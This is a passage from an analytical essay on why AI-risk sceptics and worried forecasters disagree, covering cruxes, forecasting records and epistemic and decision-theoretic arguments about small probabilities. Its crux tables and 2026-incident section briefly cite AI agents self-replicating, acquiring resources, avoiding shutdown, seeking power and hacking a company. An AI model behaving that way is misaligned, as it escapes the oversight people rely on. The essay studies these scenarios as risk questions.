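|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a 22% chance. The gap would be 30.3 points with the finding and 19.2 without it, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, apparently because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

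The reduction is small because people can't, without contradicting themselves, expect new evidence to move their estimate in one direction. If Yael thinks the finding is 31.5% likely, the possible rise and fall in Yael's estimate cancel out, and Yael's expected gap stays at 22.7 points. It shrinks only because the calculation uses 22% instead of 31.5%, which makes the reassuring result more likely than Yael thinks. For a crux to be good, the two people must disagree about whether it will happen, and the answer must matter a lot to at least one of them. Here the answer would move Yael by 11 points and Blake by almost nothing.

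An ideal crux would end a disagreement whichever way it resolved. Suppose Alice puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think extinction would be 90% likely if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Nobody in the project found a question like this. They may have missed better questions, or 2030 may be too early to reveal much about a risk that runs to 2100.

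The next table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. The figures in a row may come from different people. For comparison, the groups started at 0.10% and 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance of the event | Worried: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
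| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 30% | 30% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction by 2100 at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |

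The first row shows that evidence of these capabilities would have multiplied the median sceptic's estimate by ten, far more than any theoretical argument in the project did. But the sceptics gave such evidence only a 1% chance of appearing, so most of the expected convergence comes from the possibility that evaluators find nothing and the worried participants lower their estimates slightly. A positive finding would even have reassured some worried participants, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous systems in time.

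More surprisingly, the third row shows that the median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at only 1.3% even if AI had killed large numbers of people twice by 2030. This is coherent for someone who thinks that society would respond strongly and that killing everyone is extremely hard. Disasters on that scale would still leave the sceptics' estimates far below the worried group's.

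The last two rows show how much each side relied on its own experts. The worried participants would lower their estimates if the named alignment researchers became much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. Gus said these researchers thought very differently from him and hadn't convinced him, so he saw little reason to follow them if they changed their minds. On this question, the median pair expected to end up about 10% further apart.

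These conditional estimates are rough. The METR question had ten-minute and one-hour versions with almost the same wording. Assuming the answer was yes, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.25% in the short version and 1% in the long one.

### Hearing the case for the first time

The sceptics in the collaboration knew the arguments unusually well, but many other sceptics don't. Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Such people might respond to the arguments more than the superforecasters did. Ideally, a study of them would recruit those with estimates below 1%, give half of them the arguments, and measure small probabilities carefully.

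The Harvard event study, which the physicist Greg Kestin and the event's speaker, Nate Soares, carried out in March 2026, did none of these things. Soares talked for about 13 minutes and then answered questions and objections for about 45 minutes. Among the 89 people who filled in the survey both before and after, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine chose a higher answer afterwards and none chose a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two chose a lower answer and none chose a higher one.

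*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that newcomers change their estimates more than people who already know the arguments, as one would expect if each argument counts only once. But it provides almost no evidence about sceptics. The lowest answer on the survey was "under 5%", so a rise from one in a million to 4% would not have shown up. People who had just listened to a speaker may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Nobody checked whether the newcomers kept their higher estimates after hearing a sceptic respond.

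### Faster progress than forecasters expected

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions in the 2022 tournament had been resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three tests of language models (competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and comprehension of long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

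| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters had expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and experts in 2030. Each of the four outcomes alone favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this assumes that the outcomes were independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so the combined ratio is probably much nearer to that of a single outcome.

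This was a failure on a subject that matters to the dispute, but there are several reasons for caution before concluding that superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk are also too low. One is that the experts may simply expect all technology to move fast. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove about 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and superforecasters expected about 32 times as much.

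Another reason is that accuracy on the 38 questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk. If low estimates of extinction risk came from generally poor judgment, less accurate forecasters should have given lower estimates, but they didn't. This evidence is limited because the questions also covered subjects like climate technology and nuclear weapons. Most individual forecasters also did no better than a rule of predicting no change, which worked well because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events.

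The most important reason is that an estimate of extinction depends on much more than how capable AI becomes. The sceptics in the collaboration were already almost sure of powerful AI by 2100, so becoming certain of it would barely change their estimates. The superforecasters in the tournament could have changed theirs more. Their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, or 1% when they were asked to assume that AGI or transformative AI existed by 2070. So even if recent progress had convinced them of that assumption, their median should have risen only to about 1%, still a third of the AI experts' 3%.

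Faster AI progress matters more to sceptics whose main objection is that 2100 is too soon. One sceptic, James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. If AI arrives decades earlier than someone like him expects, some of that later risk moves into this century. The sceptics' median estimate was 12% for AI causing one of the broader set of bad outcomes between 2100 and 2200, so moving even a small part of that risk forward could considerably raise their estimate for this century.

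Other sceptics can point out that they said in 2023 what would and wouldn't change their minds. They gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the worried group's figure, and their median estimate of the risk if it did was 0.12%. A sceptic who gave that answer is being consistent if they remain unworried when an AI proves a theorem, though a critic may still think the answer was wrong.

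### What the 2026 incidents add

Dangerous behaviour by AI systems is closer to what the sceptics said would worry them. The clearest case is the Hugging Face hack of July 2026.

The hack alone doesn't resolve the METR question, which runs until the end of 2030. Breaking into a company shows that agents can get past some human defences, but a positive answer requires evaluators to conclude that models can also copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being deactivated outside a test. James listed reasons not to worry much even then: the capabilities might be marginal, the AI might never use them or harm anyone, and the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

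The incident comes closer to matching the question about developers trying to disable an AI system after it seeks power. The project listed autonomous hacking as a qualifying behaviour. The question also required the system to have cost at least $10 million to develop and its developers to try to disable or destroy it, so people could argue about whether restricting or retraining a model would count. But by the sceptics' own account, even a clear yes would only have roughly doubled the median sceptic's estimate, to 0.20%.

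Sceptics may have underestimated how alarming a real case would be. Rosenberg and colleagues report a suggestion that the two sides pictured these events differently. Asked to suppose that an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried participant might imagine it holding off a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine something that only technically met the definition. If a real incident is worse than the one a sceptic imagined, they should change their view by more than their 2023 estimate implies.

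Nobody asked the participants about combinations of events, either, so their answers don't show how far several such incidents together should move them.

### Individuals who did and didn't move

LeCun is the best-known sceptic who has given a reason for not changing his estimate. He blames the incidents on badly designed sandboxes, which is a reasonable response to one failure and fits his view that engineers will make AI safe step by step. If that explanation is right, such failures should become rarer as sandboxes improve, and it will become harder to defend if better-designed tests keep failing in the same way.

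In 2023 Marcus said "I don't know" about extinction, and in 2026 he denied that AI would kill everyone by 2030. The two statements cover different periods, so they don't show that he changed his mind.

In his review of Carlsmith's report, Aschenbrenner published the probability he gave each of its six premises. He gave only a 25% chance that the relevant kind of AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, but he has since come to expect advanced AI much sooner. If he now gave that premise 100% and kept the other five the same, his total would rise from 0.5% to 2.1%, and he would no longer count as a sceptic. Thorstad gave the same premise 75%, so raising it to 100% would increase his total only from 0.00002% to about 0.00003%.

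## Whether a low prior justifies refusing to engage with the argument

The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the project and hardly changed their estimate. Many other people think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely without having looked at the argument for it, and some of them would say they don't need to. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by dismissing the argument.

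People dismiss an argument in at least three ways. They may disbelieve its conclusion, decline to spend time on it, or decide in advance that any evidence for the conclusion must be misleading. A low prior directly supports disbelief, since someone who gives the conclusion a 0.1% probability needs no further reason to disbelieve it until they get new evidence. Whether to spend time on the argument depends on the prior, but also on how long the argument takes to read and how much harm being wrong would do. A low prior gives almost no support to dismissing future evidence, because someone at 0.1% accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and would need evidence to find out.

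*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. That is a fair reason not to rely on someone's 20% estimate, but it is easily mistaken for proof that disaster is unlikely.

### The dogmatism paradox

In a 1972 lecture, the philosopher Saul Kripke described an argument on which knowing something entitles you to ignore all evidence against it. Gilbert Harman published a version the next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a parked car. Suppose the owner is called Anna:

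1. Anna knows that her car is in the car park.
2. If her car is in the car park, any evidence that it isn't is misleading.
3. So Anna knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. People should disregard evidence that they know is misleading.
5. So Anna should disregard any evidence that her car isn't there.

If a low prior justified refusing to engage with contrary evidence, Anna, who thinks it very unlikely that her car has been towed, could ignore her friend Doug when he says he saw a truck tow away a car just like hers. She could also ignore a phone call from the towing company, and even the empty parking space.

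Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Anna knows where her car is before she talks to Doug, but she may no longer know once he tells her about the truck. If she doesn't, she also doesn't know that his report is misleading, so she has no excuse for disregarding it.

*Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow 2024) points out a gap in this solution. Before Doug speaks, Anna still knows that anything he says against her belief will be misleading, so Harman hasn't explained why she shouldn't avoid Doug or take a pill that stops her from changing her mind. Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, replies that it is irrational to intend to do something you know will be irrational when the time comes. Another reply uses probabilities. Anna's car is very probably there, but talking to Doug takes little effort and could help her a lot in the unlikely case that it's gone. Salow prefers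 a solution without probabilities, but an AI sceptic who has stated a credence of 0.1% can hardly object to using them.

Weak evidence causes a different problem for Harman. Suppose Anna knows that a coin is fair, and its first five tosses all come up heads. She probably still knows that it's fair, so she can infer that the run of heads is misleading. Yet she would be dogmatic if her confidence didn't drop at all. In *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, Simpson (2024) describes how Maria Lasonen-Aarnio used cases like this against Harman's answer. She argues that anyone who accepts his answer must either allow some dogmatism or make the bizarre-sounding claim that people aren't allowed to disregard evidence they know to be misleading.

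Simpson rejects the third step instead. He imagines a student, Elena, who knows there is an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She also thinks that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie told her the exam was cancelled, Bobbie would be right. Elena therefore knows there is an exam without believing that all evidence against it would be misleading.

A sceptic about AI catastrophe is in a weaker position than Anna or Elena, because a credence of 0.1% isn't a claim to knowledge. Before seeing any evidence, the sceptic can say only that there is a 99.9% chance that evidence for a catastrophe would be misleading. After seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of catastrophe, the sceptic should raise the estimate to 9.1%, which lowers the chance that the evidence is misleading to 90.9%.

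### Planning to stay unmoved

The Bayesian version of the objection to dogmatism relies on the rule that nobody can consistently expect new evidence to move their estimate in one direction.

Suppose a sceptic who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% is about to read the best argument that one is coming. She thinks she has a 50% chance of finding it persuasive if a catastrophe is coming, and a 5% chance if one isn't. Her overall chance of finding it persuasive is then about 5%. If she does, her estimate would rise to about 1%, and if she doesn't, it would fall to about 0.053%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 0.1%, as they should.

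Now suppose she resolves to stay at 0.1% even if the argument persuades her, but would still lower her estimate if it turned out to be weak. Her average later estimate is then 0.055%. She can expect her estimate to fall by almost half just because she plans to read the argument, which makes no sense.

She could avoid the inconsistency by ignoring weak arguments as well as persuasive ones. That may be sensible if she can't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field. But she can't extend the policy to all evidence, because she would then have to think, for example, that AI systems were as likely to seize control of a country's army if no catastrophe was coming as if one was.

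### Arguments with no visible flaw

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl accepts the dogmatist's conclusion in some cases. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies*, Fantl (2024) argues that you can sometimes know a controversial claim is true even when you can't find a flaw in an argument against it. He also holds that you should act on what you know, and that the fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it change your confidence. He concludes that when you know an argument's conclusion is false, you should disregard the argument.

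Zeno's arguments that nothing moves are a good example. Each step can seem compelling, and most readers can't say where the arguments go wrong, but nobody should become less sure that things move.

Fantl thinks amateurs can often dismiss an argument more easily than experts can, because an amateur shouldn't be surprised to miss a flaw. Suppose an amateur finds no flaw in 99% of sound arguments and 90% of unsound ones. Finding no flaw then favors the argument being sound by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. For an expert who finds no flaw in 99% of sound arguments but only 10% of unsound ones, the ratio is 9.9.

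Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, agrees that people can dismiss arguments they can't fault, but he thinks expert consensus usually explains why. A reader who finds no mistake in an industry-funded article denying that smoking causes cancer can still reject it, because they know that informed observers agree that it does and that the industry has a reason to deny it. A reviewer of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews tests Fantl's view by imagining an amateur and an expert who know the same thing and meet the same apparently flawless counterargument. The reviewer thinks that if the expert loses this knowledge, an amateur who sees that happen loses it too. Fantl accepts that an amateur may lose their knowledge on learning that an expert couldn't find a flaw.

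Fantl's rule applies only to people who know that the conclusion is false, and he admits that his book says little about how to tell whether you do. He compares the rule to "if the gun is empty, it's safe to shoot", which is true but dangerous for someone who wrongly thinks the gun is empty. A sceptic's estimate of 0.1% could be reasonable even if the sceptic doesn't know that the conclusion is false. Many philosophers think that long odds alone aren't enough for you to know that your lottery ticket will lose.

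The writer Scott Alexander argues that you can reasonably remain unpersuaded by an argument even if you don't know enough to refute it. In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different chronology of the ancient world. The book seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted each other. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should trust the professors. If false arguments sound as convincing to you as true ones, he points out, their persuasiveness isn't evidence, and you should stick with your prior.

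Alexander limits this advice. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and distrusts it mainly in unfamiliar fields full of deceptive arguments. He also thinks people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but that only they can discover that a basic belief is wrong.

Sticking with his prior and trusting the professors led Alexander to the same view of ancient history, but the two approaches can lead to very different views of AI. The median AI researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Someone who can't judge the arguments would end up far above 1% if they deferred to those researchers, but below 1% on extinction by 2100 if they deferred to superforecasters. Alexander's essay gives such a person a reason to ignore how persuasive an argument feels, but no reason to start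 with a prior of 0.1%.

### Rejecting a premise because of the conclusion

Another way to resist an argument is to treat the implausibility of its conclusion as evidence against its premises. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by saying that he was surer of having hands than of any premise in their arguments. Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, adopts David Lewis's term "Moorean fact" for something we know better than the premises of any philosophical argument against it.

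The reply is logically sound. If all the premises of a valid argument are true, the conclusion is true too, so the probability that they are all true can't be higher than the probability of the conclusion. If you are right to give the conclusion a probability of 0.1%, there is at most a 0.1% chance that every premise is true, even if you can't tell which one is false.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Suppose a sceptic gives the first premise a 90% chance. To keep her overall estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity at 0.1%, she can give that outcome at most about a 0.11% chance if AI becomes extremely powerful.

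She may not have noticed this. If someone had asked her about the second premise separately, she might have said 10%, which would make the conclusion 9% likely. Her estimates would then be inconsistent, and she would have to change at least one. Following Moore's reply, she would lower the 10% to 0.11%, while someone worried about AI would tell her to raise the 0.1% to 9%. Logic alone can't tell her which estimate to change, so she has to ask which one she had better reasons for.

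Moore could see his hands, but nobody has comparable evidence that extremely powerful AI would leave humanity alive. So "AI won't destroy humanity" doesn't look like a Moorean fact, even if it is very probably true. The argument also covers the next few thousand years, according to *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on the paper. A sceptic with a very low estimate for the period to 2100 may have a much higher one for a period that long, as the sceptics in the collaboration did for a broader set of bad outcomes.

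Moore's reply is also controversial in its original setting. William Lycan lists the standard objections, including that Moore assumes what he has to prove and that common sense deserves no special status. He adds Peter Unger's complaint that nobody has the right to hold a belief no matter what. In a more modest version, which avoids Unger's complaint, a sceptic may disbelieve the conclusion for now but must change her mind if she gets good enough evidence.

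Other critics try to find the error in the argument. Müller and Cannon set out the premises of a standard argument for AI risk and claim that it depends on two different meanings of "intelligence". If they are right, the argument fails regardless of anyone's prior, so this kind of criticism can persuade people who don't already think the conclusion is very unlikely.

### A letter about perpetual motion

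Suppose a stranger sends a physicist a letter, with 40 pages of diagrams, claiming to have built a perpetual motion machine that produces more energy than it uses. She throws the letter away, and hardly anyone would blame her. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine such machines. A sceptic might say that the argument for AI catastrophe should be dismissed in the same way.

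| | Perpetual motion letter | Argument for AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for the low prior | A law of physics that has survived a vast number of tests | Base rates that depend on the reference class, and disputed views about how AI will behave |
| Expert support | Practically none | Substantial, but experts disagree widely |
| Cost of checking | Days to find the mistake in the diagrams, but little effort to ask for a demonstration | Hours to understand the main argument, and no safe demonstration of the outcome |
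| Cost of wrongly ignoring it | Probably a delay, since the inventor can show the machine to someone else | Possibly irreversible |

The two priors differ most in their grounds. Physicists had thoroughly tested conservation of energy before the letter arrived, and it applies directly to the stranger's machine. The historical evidence against AI catastrophe is much less direct, and Laplace's rule gave a probability of extinction anywhere from 0.05% to 25%, depending on which past cases one counted.

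Concern about AI risk also has expert support. In a January 2026 House of Lords debate, a speaker cited the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Its supporters include Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and heads of AI companies. Their agreement shows that informed people have looked at the case and taken it seriously, which is a good reason to read an argument before rejecting it. It doesn't show that the risk is above 1%, and many of the supporters may have relied on the same few arguments.

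A physicist who ignores an inventor's letter about a perpetual motion machine takes only a small risk, even though a working machine would be enormously valuable, because an inventor who had one could easily prove the physicist wrong later. A mistake about AI catastrophe might leave no later opportunity to correct it. Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

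The physicist can therefore disbelieve the letter and leave it unread, but she can't dismiss all future evidence. If the machine ran in a sealed laboratory for ten years while independent physicists checked for hidden power sources and found none, she should start to doubt what she knows about energy. A sceptic about AI risk may also have good reasons for disbelief, but needs a separate reason not to read the argument.

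### When ten hours of reading are worth it

Nobody can read everything. Ballantyne notes that Aristotle's library had around 400 books, a large collection for its time, while anyone with a phone can now access far more than they could ever assess. If 1,000 strangers each warned a sceptic of a different disaster, and she gave each disaster a 0.1% chance, spending ten hours on every warning would take her about five working years.

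Curiosity aside, reading the argument is worth the time if it could change an important enough decision. Suppose the sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% manages a small charitable fund and is deciding whether to give $100,000 to AI safety research. She thinks the grant would do $20 million worth of good if a catastrophe would otherwise happen, and none if it wouldn't. At 0.1% the expected benefit is $20,000, so she won't make the grant. The argument would have to raise her estimate above 0.5% to change her decision.

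She could first spend ten hours reading the argument, which would cost $1,000 if her time is worth $100 an hour. As before, she has about a 5% chance of finding it persuasive. If she did, her estimate would rise to 0.99%, and the grant would have an expected benefit of about $198,000, or $98,000 more than it costs. A 5% chance of gaining $98,000 is worth about $5,000, which is more than the $1,000 cost of reading, so she should read the argument even though she will probably still disbelieve it.

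The table shows what happens if one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Estimate if the argument persuades her | Value of reading, before the $1,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99% | About $5,000 |
| False arguments persuade her as often as true ones | 0.1% | $0 |
| She has a 12.5% chance of being persuaded if no catastrophe is coming | 0.40% | $0 |
| She starts at one in a million | 0.001% | $0 |
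| The grant would do $200 million worth of good | 0.99% | $0 |

In the middle three rows, even a persuasive argument leaves her below the 0.5% she needs, so reading can't affect the grant. In the last row, where the stakes are higher at $200 million, the grant is already worth making at 0.1% and would still be barely worth making if she found the argument weak, so reading can't affect it there either. Higher stakes can make reading more valuable, but once they are high enough, she should make the grant without waiting to read.

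The example also shows why two people with the same estimate may reasonably spend different amounts of time on the argument. An official who writes AI policy makes more decisions that depend on the argument than most people do. Someone else could set it aside because other problems look more urgent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* discusses a version of this view, the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. That could be a good reason to work on something else, but it isn't evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

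She doesn't have to commit to all ten hours at the start, either. One hour with a good summary would often show whether the rest is worth reading.

### A prior that is low because nobody has tested it

A sceptic's reasons for not engaging with the argument can be circular. She may think it isn't worth hearing because a catastrophe is so unlikely, and think a catastrophe is unlikely because she has never heard a good argument for it. Some of the experts in Severin Field's survey, who knew little about AI safety, may be in this position.

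Someone who refuses to read any arguments for AI risk can't cite a lack of convincing ones as evidence against it. They would have seen none whether or not the risk was real, so that lack has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't lower their estimate.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a similar problem for Fantl. Fantl agrees that if a large number of historians testified on television that George Washington wasn't the first US president, you would stop knowing that he was. But you do know it until they speak, so Fantl's view seems to imply that you should change the channel before they start, which the reviewer calls "ostrich epistemology".

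The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle that if you expect to believe something later, when you will be better informed, you already have a reason to believe it now. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% but suspects that ten hours of reading would leave her at 5% should therefore be near 5% already, whether or not she does the reading.

People who expect their judgment to get worse are an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of limiting how much money you take to a bar. Someone may likewise avoid an argument because they expect it to fool them. Alexander had good evidence that he was easy to fool about ancient history. The excuse is less convincing from someone who doubts their judgment on technical subjects only when the conclusion is that AI could be dangerous.

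To avoid circular reasoning without reading the argument, a sceptic needs a reason for her low estimate that doesn't depend on having avoided the argument. She could rely on people who have studied it, such as the sceptics in the collaboration. But the worried participants had also spent weeks hearing the other side, and they stayed worried. If she trusts the sceptics only because their estimate is close to hers, her reasoning is still circular.

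## Whether a probability below 1% is low enough to ignore in practice

A person can be almost certain that their house won't burn down this year and still insure it. Their belief depends on how likely a fire is, but the decision to insure also depends on how much a fire would cost them and the price of the policy. Similarly, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can believe that AI won't cause an existential catastrophe and still want governments to spend money on preventing one. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, many of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration considered their own estimates worryingly high.

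### Big bang, low bar

The slogan "big bang, low bar" sums up Price's principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. He proposed it after a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI does today. He takes no side on how large the risk is, but he argues that the editors couldn't have had the expertise to be as certain as their dismissal required.

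Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is the worse mistake. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. He concludes that the burden of proof in the AI debate falls more heavily on those who want to set the risk aside.

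Price's main historical example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches, a thousand times higher. Since AI could kill eight billion people, Price suggests a stricter standard, that of commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He calls this rate a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI.

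By this standard, the collaboration's median sceptic, at 0.12%, is 12,000 times over the limit. Even Thorstad's 0.00002% is twice the limit.

But the aviation limit of 1 in 10 million is a risk per flight, and it's unclear what counts as a flight for AI. If each new model counts as one, 1,000 models that each met the limit would together carry a risk of up to 1 in 10,000. If several decades of AI development count as one flight, the limit for the whole period is 1 in 10 million.

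The acceptable limit on risk doesn't grow stricter in proportion to the number of deaths. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 100 passengers is an expected loss of 0.00001 lives. To keep the expected loss that low with eight billion lives at stake, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 800 trillion, and nobody could show that a powerful new technology was that safe. People accept the risks of flying partly because they want to get somewhere, so any sensible limit for AI has to take its benefits into account.

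Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything if someone claimed it could cause a big enough disaster. He answers that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". His source is a 2021 survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where worry about AI risk is common. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.00002% need not accept those respondents' estimates, and would say that the two sides disagree about the size of the probability.

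Price makes a better argument when he asks whether people who dismiss the risk have realistically estimated their chance of being wrong. Thorstad can allow for that chance and keep his estimate only if he thinks the risk would be tiny even if his model were wrong, and he would have to defend that claim too.

### Expected deaths and the cost of preventing them

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a 0.12% risk amounts to 9.6 million expected deaths, a 0.01% risk to 800,000, and a 0.00002% risk to 1,600. These figures overstate the expected deaths if the risk estimate also counts outcomes in which humanity survives but loses control. They also leave out everyone who might have lived later.

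*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (Kent, 2025) reports that physicists resisted this kind of calculation in 2000. Some had argued that particle colliders were safe because the chance of accidentally destroying the Earth was at most 2 in 100,000. Adrian Kent, a physicist, pointed out that this bound still allowed about 100,000 expected deaths, or very roughly 10 trillion if future people were counted. Thorstad's estimate is a hundredth of the collider bound, so it would mean about 1,600 expected deaths among people alive today, or about 100 billion counting future people on Kent's assumptions. Counting future people can change the result far more than choosing between Thorstad's estimate and the median sceptic's.

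Whether a policy is worthwhile depends on how much it would lower the risk, what it would cost, and what else the money could fund, so a large expected loss isn't enough to justify it. The table shows the cost per expected death prevented by a hypothetical $1 billion safety programme, counting only people alive today.

| Risk without the programme | Expected deaths | Cost per death prevented if it removes a tenth of the risk | Cost per death prevented if it removes one part in 10,000 |
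|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 9.6 million | About $1,000 | About $1 million |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | $12,500 | $12.5 million |
| 0.00002% | 1,600 | $6.25 million | $6.25 billion |

A government willing to spend up to $10 million to prevent a death should fund the more effective programme at all three risk levels, including Thorstad's, but the less effective one only at 0.12%. A charity that could prevent a death elsewhere for $5,000 should fund only the more effective programme, and only at 0.12%. So two people with the same risk estimate can reasonably disagree about whether to fund a programme, and either can reasonably support one programme and reject another.

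The calculation assumes that the programme helps. A badly designed law might increase the risk by driving development to less careful companies, and such a law would do more harm if the starting risk were higher. Kent adds that before giving much weight to a large expected loss, people should look for other dangers whose expected loss is at least as large.

Sceptics also need to check whether their estimates already assume that someone will act. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI risk estimates, discussed below, gives the example of a large asteroid heading for Earth. If we were sure to divert it, the probability of extinction would be about zero, but we would still need to divert it. If sceptics' estimates are low because they expect a strong response to early signs of danger, they can't use those estimates to argue that governments don't need to respond.

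### Cut-offs for negligible risk

Some people avoid such calculations by ignoring any risk below a chosen probability. In 1777, the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 in an essay that Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated as *Essays on Moral Arithmetic*. Mortality tables gave a 56-year-old man a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within 24 hours. Buffon argued that since healthy men of that age didn't fear dying that day, people should treat any equal or smaller probability as zero.

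The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli told Buffon that 1 in 100,000 might be a better threshold for ignoring a risk. The mortality tables included people who were already ill and did fear death, so the risk that healthy men ignored had to be smaller. Buffon also considered the objection that someone who receives a large deposit from a friend will record it in writing the same day, in case he dies. He replied that people do this out of courtesy to the friend, not from fear of death. But the record would be no use to the friend unless sudden death were possible.

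Small daily risks also add up. A 1 in 10,000 chance of death each day becomes about 3.6% over a year, which few people would call zero. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar point about seatbelts. The risk of dying on any one drive is tiny, but the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so a policy of always wearing a seatbelt makes sense.

Applying Buffon's cut-off to AI raises the same problem. The worried participants' median of 20% by 2100 is equivalent to a risk of about 1 in 130,000 per day, which Buffon would also treat as zero. A cut-off is meaningless without a time period, because almost any risk falls below it if the period is short enough.

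Regulators call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore. A common cut-off is a lifetime risk of one in a million for each person exposed, but proposals vary widely. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) mentions a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, and quotes the philosopher Martin Peterson, who writes that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. The table lists these cut-offs and the sceptics' estimates in order. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods and Price's refers to a single flight.

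| Probability | Proposed cut-off | Estimate of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250 (0.4%) | | Garfinkel |
| About 1 in 830 (0.12%) | | Median sceptic in the collaboration |
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | Buffon | Upper bound attributed to LeCun |
| 1 in 100,000 | Bernoulli | |
| 1 in a million | Common regulatory level | |
| 1 in 5 million (0.00002%) | | Thorstad |
| 1 in 10 million | Price's aviation standard | |
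| 1 in a trillion | Peterson | |

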